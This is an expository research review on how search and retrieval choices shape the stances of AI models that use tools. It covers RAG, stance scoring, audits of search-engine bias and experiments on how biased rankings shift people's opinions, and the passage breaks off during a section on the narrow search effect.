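# How retrieval and search choices shape the stances of AI models that use tools

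## How a model that searches arrives at a position

A large language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of the words before it. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all run on such models. Developers train them in steps, which *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) describes. The model first learns to predict the next piece of text in very large collections of text. Developers then train it on questions paired with good replies, so that it answers a question instead of continuing with another one. Human raters then rank several answers to the same prompt, and further training moves the model toward the kind of answer they preferred. Everything the model has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that make it up.

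Weights are an awkward place to keep knowledge. Training ends on some date, and nobody can look up where a given claim came from. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, proposed a remedy that gave the field its name for the technique. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers from documents that a program fetches and places in its input. Their program, the retriever, turned the question and each of 21 million Wikipedia passages into lists of numbers and picked the five or ten passages that matched the question best. A second component, the generator, wrote the answer. If x is the question, z a passage and y an answer, one version of the system gave each possible answer the probability

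p(y|x) ≈ Σ p(z|x) · p(y|x, z), summed over the retrieved passages.

Each passage's contribution to the probability of an answer is the retriever's rating of the passage multiplied by how likely the generator is to write that answer after reading it. Doubling the rating doubles the contribution, so the retriever's ratings directly affect the answer.

That system retrieved for every question and used the question itself as the query. Current models have more freedom because they work through tool calls, which are short, structured requests that the model writes and the surrounding software carries out. *Web search tool*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, gives an example about the birth date of the mathematician Claude Shannon. The model writes the query "claude shannon birth date", the software returns a Wikipedia page, and the model answers with a citation to it. The model can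 repeat this process many times within one answer. The details of the search hardly matter for a birth date, since any sensible query finds the same date, but they may matter a good deal for a contested question.

### Six stages between question and answer

Suppose a user asks, "Should the country build more nuclear power stations?" The process has six stages: the model decides to search, it writes queries, the search tool ranks the results, and the model opens pages, chooses sources, and writes the answer. The country is invented, and the biases described here are possible rather than measured.

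The model first decides whether to search. According to Anthropic, Claude searches when a request depends on current or changing information and answers directly when it draws on stable knowledge. The nuclear question fits both descriptions, because arguments about radioactive waste have changed little in decades, while building costs and electricity prices change every year. A model that treats the question as stable knowledge answers as it would with search switched off, and its argument may then rest on cost figures from its training years. Developers can influence the decision to search through the system prompt, which contains standing instructions placed ahead of the conversation. The decision also depends on the product. On one of its interfaces, OpenAI offers a search model that always retrieves before it replies, and on another the model chooses whether to search. *Characterizing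 Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that models differ widely in how often they search.

If the model does search, the text it sends to the search tool, called the executed query, usually differs from the user's words. On nuclear power, the model could reasonably search for "new nuclear plant cost overruns" or "nuclear power energy security benefits", and each query is likely to return pages that mostly favour one side. Writing several queries helps only if they look for evidence on different sides.

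The search tool, which may be a web index, a social media search or a private collection, returns documents in some order. All the documents it returns during one answer make up the retrieved set. Search engines rank mainly by relevance, which does not guarantee a spread of viewpoints, as *Evaluation Metrics for Measuring Bias in Search Engine Results* (2022) points out. An industry association and an anti-nuclear campaign may both have pages that fit the query perfectly, yet one comes first and the other twentieth. Developers can also influence which documents are returned. OpenAI lets them restrict a search to up to 100 named domains, or block up to 100, and Anthropic lets them localise results to a city or region. A search localised to a town that hopes for a reactor and its jobs could return rather different news from one localised to the capital.

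Search results often contain only a title and a short extract, so the model next chooses which pages to read in full. OpenAI's reasoning models can also search within a page. A model that searches a long government energy review for "cost" gets a different impression of it from one that searches for "emissions". With newer versions of Anthropic's tool, Claude can write and run code that filters the results before they reach its input, which removes some text before the model reads it. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) separate three routes to a wrong answer at this point: the opposing evidence never appeared in the results, it appeared but the model didn't open it, or the model opened it and still answered wrongly. A reader who sees only the final text cannot tell which of these happened.

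The model then selects which pages to rely on. Suppose the energy ministry forecasts that new reactors will be low-cost, while the national audit office, based on the last two reactors, does not. Both are official sources, and the answer may depend on whose figures the model uses. The documents the answer cites form the cited set, which is usually smaller than the retrieved set. OpenAI gives developers a full list of the web addresses the model consulted and notes that it is often longer than the list of citations. Someone who checks only the citations therefore misses the pages the model read but did not cite.

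Models working from the same pages and figures can still word their verdicts differently. "Yes, provided that costs come down" and "No, unless costs come down" state the same condition but give opposite answers. A model may also set out the arguments without giving a verdict. The developer's written rules can affect this stage, and Timoneda notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both publish theirs.

*Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes these stages as a loop. In each round, the model's query depends on the history of what it has found so far. The documents that come into view depend on the query, the ranking and the pool of available documents. The model then selects a document based on the history, the query and what is in view. The result joins the history, which shapes the next round and the decision to stop. For example, an early page about a reactor that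 ran years late could prompt a query about that reactor, which brings up more pages on delays, and the model could stop before it sees anything on the other side. Its final report might still summarise those pages faithfully, with every citation correct. Experiments are needed to measure how much this mechanism changes real answers.

### Stance, and what it is not

Stance here means the position an answer takes on a contested question, whether for, against or neutral. It differs from tone. Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, labelled tweets for both because a person can express the same stance in positive or negative language. They found that tone helps predict stance but is not enough to determine it. *Stance Detection* (2023) gives an example with a happy tone but a negative stance toward Trump: "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!"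 Similarly, an answer on nuclear power can be gloomy throughout, about blackouts and a warming climate, and still firmly support new reactors.

Stance also differs from source leaning, which is a rating of an outlet's general political position. A conservative newspaper may run an article opposing new nuclear reactors because of their cost to taxpayers, and a left-leaning magazine may support them because of climate change. *Evaluation Metrics for Measuring Bias in Search Engine Results* measures stance and ideology separately because one does not necessarily follow from the other. Counting the left-wing and right-wing outlets an answer cites is therefore a poor substitute for checking the stance of each cited page.

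The distinction between one-sidedness and factual error matters most to people who audit these systems. An answer about nuclear power might make three true points: several recent reactors ran far over budget, spent fuel stays dangerous for thousands of years, and solar farms take less time to build. Another might make the equally true points that reactors run at night, emit almost no carbon while operating and need little land. A fact-checker would pass either answer, though each gives only one side of the argument. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) observe in *Factual Yet One-Sided* that common quality measures for RAG also miss this problem. These measures check whether the answer agrees with its documents and whether the documents suit the question, so an answer that faithfully restates one-sided material can do well on both.

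### The stance score

To compare systems, or one system before and after a change, an auditor needs a number. Yang and colleagues have a separate model label each answer as for, neutral or against, and then take the average:

s = (1/n) Σ v, with v = +1 for an answer in favour, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for one against.

The score runs from −1 to +1. If a model answers ten questions about nuclear policy, all worded so that "for" means for nuclear power, and six answers are for, two neutral and two against, then s = (6 − 2)/10 = +0.4. The consistent wording matters because, on a mix of topics where "for" sometimes suits the left and sometimes the right, the score would measure readiness to agree with proposals more than political direction. Five answers for and five against give the same score, 0, as ten neutral answers, so it makes sense to publish the three counts next to the score.

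Yang and colleagues leave refusals out of the average and report their number separately, because scoring them as 0 can understate a model's lean. Suppose a new version of the same model refuses five of the ten questions and answers the rest with three for, one neutral and one against. The average of its answers is still (3 − 1)/5 = +0.4, but counting the refusals as 0 would reduce it to 2/10 = +0.2. They also exclude and count answers that a content filter blocked and cases where the labelling model's output was unreadable.

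Leaving refusals out of the score can distort it, because a model may refuse selectively. If the original model had declined only the two questions on which it came out against, its score would have risen from +0.4 to 6/8 = +0.75. A simple safeguard is to calculate the lowest and highest scores that the missing answers could produce. For the version with five refusals, the score over all ten questions would be −0.3 if every missing answer were against and +0.7 if every one were for. That range is too wide for the +0.4 to be a good guide to the full set of questions.

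Systems that behave very differently can have the same average stance. On a scale from 0 to 10 for abortion, a system that refuses everyone, one that always gives a balanced answer and one that tells liberals and conservatives what each already thinks could all have a mean of 5. In Timoneda's 2026 experiment, GPT-5.5 mirrored its users on abortion, while Gemma 4 refused nearly all of them. Timoneda also counts an answer that takes no position as a refusal, whereas Yang and colleagues have a neutral category, so refusal rates from the two studies are not comparable. Any audit has to state how it separates refusals from neutral answers.

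### The lean before the search

Before a model searches, its weights already hold some inclination on the nuclear question, left by the text it learned from, the raters' preferences and the developer's rules. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 24 politically sensitive issues, using five prompting techniques. The models often took opposing stances. Some positions changed with the prompting technique, while others stayed the same under all five. In disputes between countries with different languages, models tended to favour the side whose language the prompt used.

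Retrieval does not erase what the weights hold. When no retrieved passage contained the right answer, the system of Lewis and colleagues still answered 11.8% of the questions in one test correctly. That is a result about facts. For political leanings, Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, proposed a simple relation:

R = k·E + L + ε

Here R is the lean of the model's answers with retrieval, L is the lean of the model alone, and E is the lean of the documents the retriever ranks first. The factor k is the model's sensitivity to E, and ε covers everything else, such as the quality and relevance of the documents. Leans run from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative). Kim and colleagues trained retrievers with different leans, attached them to six models from 2024, and found that R rose roughly linearly with E. The slope was shallower for politics than for gender, their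 other test case.

Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in the test, scored −0.81 on political questions without retrieval, and the unmodified retriever scored −0.43. Both scores lean liberal, so those two terms alone should have pushed the answers further left. With retrieval, the model instead scored −0.47, closer to the centre, which means ε in the equation must be at least +0.34. Having a document to read evidently moved the answers, apart from any effect of the document's lean. On the gender questions, by contrast, Llama 3.1 8B became more lopsided with retrieval, moving from −0.52 to −0.62. The final stance therefore mixes the model's lean with what it retrieved, but not by a fixed formula, and figures for 2024 models do not necessarily apply to those of late 2026.

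To measure how much each of the six stages contributes to the final stance, an experimenter has to change one stage and hold the others constant. If a model scores +0.4 on the ten nuclear questions with search switched off and +0.1 with it on, the drop of 0.3 might come from queries about cost, from a ranking that favours campaign groups, from pages the model never opened, or from the mere presence of documents.

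## What audits of search engines found, and how they measured it

Researchers were auditing search engines long before language models began to use them. Companies keep their ranking methods secret, so auditors send an engine chosen queries, record the results, and infer from the pattern how the engine treats different topics, places or users. These audits examine which documents a search tool returns and in what order. They indicate how much slant can enter before a model reads anything, but not what the model would do with the results.

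### Ways of collecting results

The simplest audit uses a script to send fixed queries from a browser with no history and no account. Trielli and Diakopoulos (2019), in *Search as News Curator*, ran 188 different queries about current news this way in late 2017 and recorded Google's "Top Stories" box once a minute for 24 hours. Because the browser, the language and the server's location stayed the same, differences between results came from the query or the time of the search. The drawback is that few real users search with no history and no account.

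Auditors can restore some realism, one feature at a time, by simulating users. They program browsers, known as bots or sock puppets, to type, scroll and visit websites as a person would, and give them different locations, languages or browsing histories. If all the bots send the same query at the same time, breaking news can't explain differences in their results. To place a bot in another country, auditors route its traffic through a proxy, an intermediary computer there. They can also vary location very precisely. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Systems* (2021) describes an audit that compared Google's results for 240 queries from 59 sets of GPS coordinates over 30 days. However, bots have sparse, invented histories, and a search engine may treat a visitor differently if it detects a bot.

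Some audits collect results from volunteers. For *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search*, Robertson, Jiang and colleagues (2018) recruited 187 people to install a browser extension that collected results pages from their own computers. These pages reflect real accounts and histories, but the auditor loses control. When volunteers type their own queries, two of them may see different results because they typed different words, and the auditor can separate the causes only with statistics. As a compromise, auditors can ask people what they would type and then run those queries from a clean browser, which isolates the effect of the wording.

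### Bias in the pool and bias from the ranking

A results page can lean one way because most of the matching documents do, or because the engine puts the documents on that side at the top. Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Search Bias*, devised a way to separate the two. Every item gets a score s between −1 and +1. Input bias is the average score of all n items that match the query:

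IB = (1/n) Σ sᵢ

This is the lean a user would see, on average, if the engine showed matching items at random. Output bias describes the ranked list and gives more weight to the top. First calculate B(i), the average score of the first i items, for each rank i. Then average those running means over the first r ranks:

OB(r) = (1/r) Σ B(i), for i = 1 to r

Ranking bias is what the ordering adds: RB(r) = OB(r) − IB.

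If ten documents on the nuclear question are split evenly between for (+1) and against (−1), input bias is 0. Suppose the top three results are for, for and against. The running means are 1, 1 and 1/3, so output bias over three ranks is (1 + 1 + 1/3)/3 = 0.78, all of which comes from the ranking. A plain average of the three scores would be only 0.33. Output bias is higher because its formula gives the first document 61% of the weight, the second 28% and the third 11%. If the opposing document were ranked first instead, output bias would be −0.22.

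However, an auditor needs results from many queries to distinguish bias from chance. If an engine shuffled these ten documents at random, the ranking bias would be at least 0.78 in one direction or the other in four out of nine shuffles.

Kulshrestha and colleagues tried the method on Twitter during a week in December 2015 that included two US presidential debates. They sent 25 queries and saved the top 20 results every ten minutes. Twitter suited the method because its data stream also supplied the pool of matching tweets, more than 8.2 million of them, whereas nobody outside a web search company can list every matching page. The researchers scored each tweet by its author's likely politics, with +1 for Democratic and −1 for Republican, and inferred those politics from the accounts the author followed. The scores therefore measure the source's leaning, not the tweet's stance. When human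 raters judged the text of 881 tweets, their judgments mostly agreed with the author-based scores on strongly partisan tweets but hardly at all on weakly partisan ones.

| Twitter query, December 2015 | Input bias | Added by ranking | Output bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of Democratic candidates (average) | 0.38 | +0.14 | 0.52 |
| Names of Republican candidates (average) | 0.07 | −0.18 | −0.11 |
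| "republican debate" | 0.27 | +0.26 | 0.53 |
| "rep debate" | 0.40 | −0.09 | 0.31 |

On average, the ranking moved the results for each party's candidates toward that party, and it reversed the lean of the results for Republican candidates. The two debate queries refer to the same event, but the ranking moved one set of results toward the Democrats and the other slightly toward the Republicans. A model that abbreviates a word in its query could therefore get tweets from a noticeably different set of authors. Sorting the tweets only by retweets or only by likes produced similar ranking biases for most queries, so popularity probably explains much of the effect.

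### Four engines and two models before the 2024 elections

*Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (Damião, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of both kinds of system. The researchers collected most of their data in the week before each of two 2024 elections, the European Parliament election in June and the US presidential election in November. They used bots to query Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo from Austria, Germany, Ireland, Poland and Portugal, and from 15 US counties with different voting histories. They also put similar questions to two chatbots, Microsoft's Copilot, which could search the web, and OpenAI's ChatGPT, which could not.

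The queries did not name any party or politician. Typical ones were "european parliament parties" and "who should I vote for US elections 2024". The models gave 205 answers, and the engines returned 4,358 first pages of results. Those pages came from repeated runs of only six different queries for Europe, in English and the national languages, and twelve for the United States. Because repeated runs of one query tend to return much the same page, the researchers also ran statistical tests that treated each query as a single observation.

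The researchers measured visibility, meaning how often the results mentioned each political side. For search engines they counted mentions only in headlines and web addresses, and for models they used the whole answer. GPT-4o extracted the names, and the researchers checked all of the European output and samples of the American output. They sorted European parties into five families: radical left, mainstream left, Greens, mainstream right and radical right. In the United States, where they expected neutral queries to bring up both main parties, they also counted mentions of political issues. They used voter surveys to classify each issue by how much more it mattered to Republicans or to Democrats. Finally, they subtracted a benchmark from each side's share of mentions. The benchmarks were the previous election result, current polls and coverage in popular news outlets.

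In Europe, all four engines mentioned the radical right more than any other party family. On Yahoo and DuckDuckGo, it received more mentions than all the others combined. Its share of mentions on Google was 32 percentage points above its 2019 election result, 30 above its polling and 17 above its share of news coverage. The pattern held across countries, except on Google in Germany and Austria. These shares cover only the search results that named somebody, which made up 7% of Bing's results in Europe.

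In the United States, the engines named the two parties about equally often, with a small but consistent tilt toward Republicans. They differed much more on issues. Of the Google results that raised an issue the researchers had classified, 83% concerned one that mattered more to Republican voters. The figure was still 62% after the researchers removed the economy, which concerns nearly everyone. Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo were fairly balanced but leaned slightly toward Democratic priorities.

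The models were more even-handed. In Europe, ChatGPT mentioned the radical right more than polls or past election results would predict, though not more than news coverage would, and it gave the Greens more attention than most benchmarks. Damião and colleagues report no radical-right lead for Copilot. On American issues, ChatGPT raised topics that matter mainly to Republicans almost twice as often as topics that matter mainly to Democrats, but overall it tracked voters' priorities more closely than Google did. Copilot's mix of issues closely resembled that of Bing, which Microsoft also owns. This would be expected if search results shape a model's answers, but the audit can't confirm the link because it did not record what Copilot searched for or read.

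The model results need some caution because the paper's details conflict and none of the models is current. The main text gives GPT-4o as the version of ChatGPT in the European test, but the appendix lists ChatGPT-3.5 and dates some of the answers to June 2025, a year after the vote. The refusal figures also conflict, with Copilot declining 20% of the European questions overall but at least 25% in every country. It seems clear that the public versions of ChatGPT and Copilot declined some European questions and no American ones, and that ChatGPT declined no questions when the researchers used OpenAI's developer interface.

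The larger limitation is that these figures count mentions without measuring their tone. A headline warning voters against a far-right party counts as much as one praising it, so the figures can't be used as a stance score. Damião and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that visibility can affect votes whatever the tone.

### Scoring outlets by their audience

Many earlier audits scored the outlets on the page instead of the names in the headlines. Robertson and colleagues gave each website a partisan audience score based on how often registered Democrats and Republicans on Twitter shared links to it. Scores range from −1 (shared only by Democrats) to +1 (shared only by Republicans). A score of 0 means that both groups shared the site equally, but its content may not be neutral. In the pages from the 187 volunteers, results near the bottom leaned further left than those near the top. Google's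 ranking therefore shifted the average lean to the right, compared with counting every position equally. The researchers found little sign of a "filter bubble", in which an engine shows users results that match their politics.

In Trielli and Diakopoulos's 2019 audit, left-leaning outlets received 62% of the appearances in Top Stories and right-leaning outlets received 11%, with the rest unrated. A study of search results for political candidates found mostly centrist outlets, a slight lean toward the centre-left, and no overall bias for either party, according to Stanford University (2019).

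These findings do not necessarily contradict Damião and colleagues' result for the radical right, because the two methods measure different things. If a left-leaning newspaper publishes many articles on the rise of the far right, one method counts them toward the left and the other toward the radical right. Neither method measures the stance of the articles themselves.

*Auditing the Partisanship of Google Search Snippets* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) scored the political language of the short extracts on Google's results pages and of the pages they came from, and found that the extracts were generally more partisan. A model that uses similar extracts to decide which pages to open could get a more partisan impression than the full pages would give.

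### The same query from different places

In *Digital Gatekeeping*, Damião, Reis and colleagues (2025) tested whether people who type the same words about the Israel–Palestine conflict get the same results. In spring 2024 they placed bots in Israel, Saudi Arabia, Brazil and New York, and had them search DuckDuckGo, Google and Yahoo. Half of the 54 queries were about the conflict and half were everyday queries such as "how to tie a tie". One group of bots differed only in location. A second also used the main language of each place as its browser language, and a third had also visited 20 news pages before searching.

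To compare two ranked lists, the researchers used rank-biased overlap:

RBO = (1 − p) Σ pᵈ⁻¹ · A(d), summed over every depth d

A(d) is the proportion of the first d results that the two lists share, and p, here 0.7, controls how quickly the weight falls with depth. The difference between the lists is D = 1 − RBO, which ranges from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with no pages in common. If two lists differ only in the order of their first two results, D is 0.3.

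Location changed the results more for queries about the conflict than for everyday ones. Earlier work had suggested location matters mostly for searches such as "airport" or "pizza". Differences in browser language widened the gap, especially on Google. Browsing history widened it further on all three engines, but the increase was statistically significant only for Google. Google's stated policy is not to use the browsing history of people who are logged out.

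D measures only how much two lists differ, and two lists with no page in common could still favor the same side. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o and paid human raters label news articles from the results as pro-Israel, pro-Palestine or neutral. GPT-4o labeled more articles pro-Palestine than pro-Israel, while the human raters did the reverse. GPT-4o also labeled many more articles neutral. Under both sets of labels, pro-Palestine articles made up a smaller share of the top three results than of the whole page on Google and DuckDuckGo, and the size of this gap depended on location. Yahoo's mix of stances varied little by location. The proxy service had no suitable addresses in Palestine, Lebanon or Iran, so the audit may have missed the places where pro-Palestine coverage is most prominent.

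### How much depends on the user

What people type and what they click may both matter more than the ranking. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, tested this with volunteers during the 2018 and 2020 US elections. They compared the news outlets Google showed people, the outlets people clicked on in those results, and the outlets they visited in all their browsing. On the audience scale from −1 to +1, the average gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats in 2020 was 0.037 for the results shown, 0.096 for the results clicked and 0.134 for all browsing. In 2018 the gaps were 0.062, 0.106 and 0.206. The small gap in what Google showed was largely due to differences in queries and demographics.

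Users' choices therefore separated the two camps more than Google's results did. But this comparison measures only differences between users, so it would miss a slant that was the same for everyone. Tech Policy Press' *Strong Republicans Asymmetrically Select Into Echo Chambers When Searching Google, Researchers Conclude* reports that the researchers did not think their findings cleared Google's algorithms, and notes that a few hundred volunteers is a tiny sample of Google's users. Ranking also affects what users click. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) concluded that when people chose news from search results, an outlet's rank mattered more than their familiarity with it.

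The evidence on wording is mixed. In *Partisan search behavior and Google results in the 2018 U.S. midterm elections* (2020), Trielli and Diakopoulos asked liberals and conservatives in three states what they would type to learn about a Senate candidate. They measured overlap as the number of shared items divided by the size of the smaller set. The average overlap between the two groups was 0.17 for queries but 0.45 for results. The distribution of websites was almost the same for both groups, with a correlation of 0.985. The correlation was still 0.970 when the researchers kept only the queries unique to one group or the other.

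These queries made similar results more likely, because more than half contained little beyond the candidate's name or the election. Queries about issues leave more room for opinion. Ekström, Madison and colleagues (*The search query filter bubble*, 2023) studied 48 queries on eight topics, including abortion and immigration, to see whether people's choice of query could itself create a filter bubble. Damião and colleagues (2026) cite the study as evidence that politically charged queries return results that reinforce a bias.

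When an AI model searches, it makes both of these choices for the user. The partisan differences that Robertson and colleagues traced to people's clicks would then depend on which pages the model opens, and the model's habits would affect everyone who uses it.

### Does a skewed page simply reflect what exists?

If eight of the ten results for a query on nuclear power oppose it, a defender of the search engine could argue that the results only reflect the views of most published pages, or of the best ones.

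Trielli and Diakopoulos tested the argument about quantity by comparing their 2017 Top Stories results with GDELT, a database that monitors news from around the world, for the same queries and dates. Among articles with a rated source, left-leaning outlets published 76% of those in Top Stories (3.2 for every one from a right-leaning outlet) and 69% of those in GDELT (about 2.2 for every one). Most of the skew was therefore already in the supply of news, and Google's selection added a little. The GDELT figure is uncertain, though, because the ratings covered only the 500 outlets that Facebook users shared most, which left 84% of the GDELT articles unrated.

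Supply can't explain the results for Republican candidates on Twitter, where the pool of tweets leaned slightly Democratic but the top results leaned Republican. Popularity may explain the difference, but ranking by popularity is itself the company's decision. Ranking can also reduce a lean. Petrova (2026), in *Does Google Search favor a liberal view on immigration?*, describes a Swedish study in which Google's links on immigration were slightly positive overall, but neutral sources tended to rank highest.

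For the European election, comparing search results with news coverage partly tests whether the supply of content explains the bias. The radical right was still 17 points above the news benchmark on Google. Damião and colleagues could not determine why. They suggest that users may search for and click on these parties more, or that the parties may be better at making their pages rank highly. More clicks may also move pages higher in the results, which brings more clicks. The size of the bias also depends on the benchmark, and nobody has settled whether search results should reflect seats, polls, press coverage or an equal share for each side.

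If the more careful pages on a topic mostly favour one side, an engine that ranks by quality will produce a lean, and forcing balance would make the results worse. Robertson and colleagues rated news outlets for reliability in their election study, and found at least one unreliable outlet on only 0.72% of the results pages that the average volunteer saw in 2020. Unreliable outlets therefore probably caused little of the lean they measured, but Google could still have favoured one side among reliable outlets. Testing for that would require comparing the ranks of equally well-supported pages on opposite sides, which none of these audits did.

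Even if the supply or quality of pages fully explains the lean in the results, the reader or model still sees eight pages against and two for. The explanation matters more for choosing a remedy. A different search tool may remove a lean caused by the ranking. If the lean comes from the pool of pages being ranked, reranking them can only move the two supporting pages up, and finding more requires a different query or collection.

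## Experiments on how search results change people's opinions

An audit can show that a results page leans one way, but not whether the lean changes anyone's opinion. To test this, researchers randomly assign people to groups that see different results on the same topic, and ask for their opinions before and after the search. Because the assignment is random, any large difference between the groups' final opinions should come from the results.

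### The search engine manipulation effect

Epstein and Robertson published the best-known experiments of this kind in 2015. Their paper named the search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and reports five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Epstein (2023) includes the full paper in his testimony to a US Senate committee.

The researchers built a mock search engine called Kadoodle, which listed 30 real web pages about an election, six to a screen. The first four experiments used Australia's 2010 election, because the American participants knew almost nothing about the candidates, Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott. One group saw the pages most favourable to Gillard first and those most favourable to Abbott last. A second group saw the reverse, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither. Everyone could open all 30 pages. Participants read short biographies,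 said whom they would vote for, searched for up to 15 minutes and then chose again.

The paper's headline finding is that biased rankings can shift the voting preferences of undecided voters by "20% or more". That percentage comes from a measure the researchers call vote manipulation power:

VMP = (x′ − x) / x

Here x is the number of people who chose the candidate favoured by their search ranking before they searched, and x′ is the number who did so afterwards. VMP is therefore the percentage increase in the favoured candidate's votes. Many people misread it as the share of voters who changed their minds, which is much smaller. The last column below gives the net gain as a share of everyone who saw a biased ranking.

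| Experiment | Votes for favoured candidate, before → after | VMP | Net gain as share of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego 1 | 31 → 46 | 48.4% | 22.1% |
| San Diego 2 | 30 → 49 | 63.3% | 27.9% |
| San Diego 3 | 30 → 41 | 36.7% | 16.2% |
| US, online | 701 → 961 | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| India, 2014 election | 728 → 805 | 10.6% | 3.6% |

The online experiment in the United States gives the most reliable estimate for unfamiliar candidates, because 1,400 people saw a biased ranking. The control group moved about six percentage points towards Gillard. After allowing for that shift, a favourable ranking gained either candidate 18 or 19 points, a large effect for about five minutes of searching.

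Epstein and Robertson themselves describe VMP at one point as the proportion of undecided voters who can be swayed. Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, a critique published by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, objects that it adds up gains for opposing candidates, while a real manipulator would favour only one. However, the number does have a legitimate use. The paper estimates the largest winning margin that a search company could overturn as

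W = i · u · VMP

where i is the share of voters who are online and u is the share of those who are undecided. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 voters are online and 80 of those are undecided, split 40 to 40. A VMP of 25% changes the split to 50 to 30. Only ten people have switched, but the margin is now 20 votes, or 2% of the electorate, as the formula predicts. The formula also assumes that all 80 people search, see the biased ranking and keep their new opinion until they vote.

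The "20%" figure is more doubtful for the Indian experiment, the only one with real voters in a current campaign. VMP there was 10.6%, and it reached 19.8% only after the researchers removed 56 people who had first supported the candidate favoured by the ranking and then switched away. Removing these people is bound to raise the result. The researchers argue that a search company could avoid showing such people a biased ranking, but the company would have to identify them in advance. Zweig calculates that the rankings in India shifted between 2% and 4% of all participants, depending on the candidate.

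An 80% figure also circulates, which is the VMP for moderate Republicans in the American online experiment. Its published margin of error implies that only about 20 of these participants had initially chosen the favoured candidate. Zweig points out that anyone who checks enough subgroups will find an extreme result by chance. Even so, *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later paper from Epstein's group, describes the 2015 result as a shift in the preferences of "between 20% and 80% of undecided voters".

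### Warnings and alternating results

In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (2017), Epstein, Robertson and colleagues repeated the experiment with Britain's 2015 election and tested ways to weaken the effect. The 3,600 participants came from 39 countries, although 86% were in the United States. Half of the 30 pages strongly favoured David Cameron and the other half Ed Miliband.

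When people saw no warning, VMP was 39.0%, close to the earlier American result. A banner stating that the rankings favoured a named candidate reduced it to 22.1%. When the researchers also labelled each result with the candidate it favoured, VMP fell to 13.8%, and people spent more time on lower-ranked pages. Only a list that alternated between results favouring each candidate eliminated the effect.

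Noticing the bias did not protect people by itself. Among participants who saw no warning, the 8.1% who showed awareness of the bias moved further towards the favoured candidate (a VMP of 67.9%) than the rest (36.8%). The researchers detected awareness by asking participants whether anything about the results had "bothered" them and searching the replies for words such as "slanted". This method probably misses many people, since it identified only 23.4% as aware even when every result carried a label.

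Both remedies require knowing which candidate each page favours. Independent raters judged this for 30 pages, but a search engine would need to do it automatically for any topic, and labelling errors could create a new bias.

### How far the results apply outside the laboratory

In the Australian experiments, the candidates were unfamiliar and the voters had no stake in the result. In the American online sample, VMP was 38.7% among people who knew little about the candidates and 19.3% among those who knew more. The Indian participants knew their candidates well, and the effect was smaller still. That experiment took place amid rival campaign messages, but while participants searched, they saw only the results the researchers had arranged.

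The rankings were also far more extreme than those that audits have found. Using the ranking bias formula of Kulshrestha and colleagues, Epstein and colleagues measured a bias of about 2.8 on a scale from −5 to +5, equivalent to 0.57 on a scale from −1 to +1. The largest ranking bias in the Twitter examples given earlier was 0.26. The two numbers are only roughly comparable, because the first is based on ratings of pages and the second on ratings of authors, but the experiments clearly tested strong bias.

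Another objection is that participants searched once and answered immediately, so the change might fade within hours. Epstein and Robertson acknowledge this and expect repeated exposure during a campaign to strengthen the effect. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, also from Epstein's group, reports larger shifts as people see more content with the same bias. By contrast, in *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search*, Wang and Liu (2024) gave 1,321 people three queries each on a debated topic and found that most attitude change happened at the first. Later results may therefore change opinions less than the first page does, at least within one sitting.

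Biased search rankings can also change opinions on topics other than elections. In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) used the same method with 1,137 Americans. The number of participants who agreed with the view their ranking favored rose by 25.0% for artificial intelligence, 30.9% for fracking and 17.8% for whether people are born gay. In the AI experiment, that number rose from 124 to 155 out of 246, a net gain of 12.6% of participants. The researchers had screened out anyone with strong beliefs on the topic, so these results provide little evidence about people who have already made up their minds.

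### Does order matter, or what people read?

An independent test raises doubts about why the effect occurs. When a ranking puts one side at the top, people may give more weight to what they read first (an order effect), or they may read more pages from that side because they stop before reaching the rest. Either could explain Epstein and Robertson's findings, since at least five of the six results on the first screen favoured one candidate and participants spent most of their time there.

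Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021), in *This Is Not What We Ordered*, isolated the effect of order by showing people ten results with equal numbers for and against, in orders with three levels of ranking bias. The participants had mild opinions on one of five debated topics, such as whether zoos should exist. Most changed their attitude after searching, but the order of the results made no detectable difference. Further analysis suggested that people moved towards whichever view was more common among the results they examined. The researchers had planned the test of order in advance but not the further analysis, so its evidence is weaker.

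In the 2024 study *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval*, people received up to ten search results in either the most or the least biased order. The bias of the ranking predicted opinion change only among people who clicked at least one result. This suggests that seeing the list was not enough to change opinions, but people chose whether to click, so those who did may already have been more open to persuasion.

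Users can also resist biased search results or stop searching. In *Navigating the Thin Line* (2024), an experiment with 257 people, those who saw biased results interacted less with the page and tended to read more content that opposed their views. Nineteen per cent abandoned the search, which the researchers attribute to a probable backfire effect, in which trying to persuade people makes them more resistant.

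### The narrow search effect

All these experiments fixed the topic and the pool of results, and the 2017 study also fixed the query. Outside the laboratory, people choose their own search terms. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, examined this choice in 21 studies with 9,906 participants. They claim that people's beliefs influence the terms they type and that those terms return results that maintain those beliefs.

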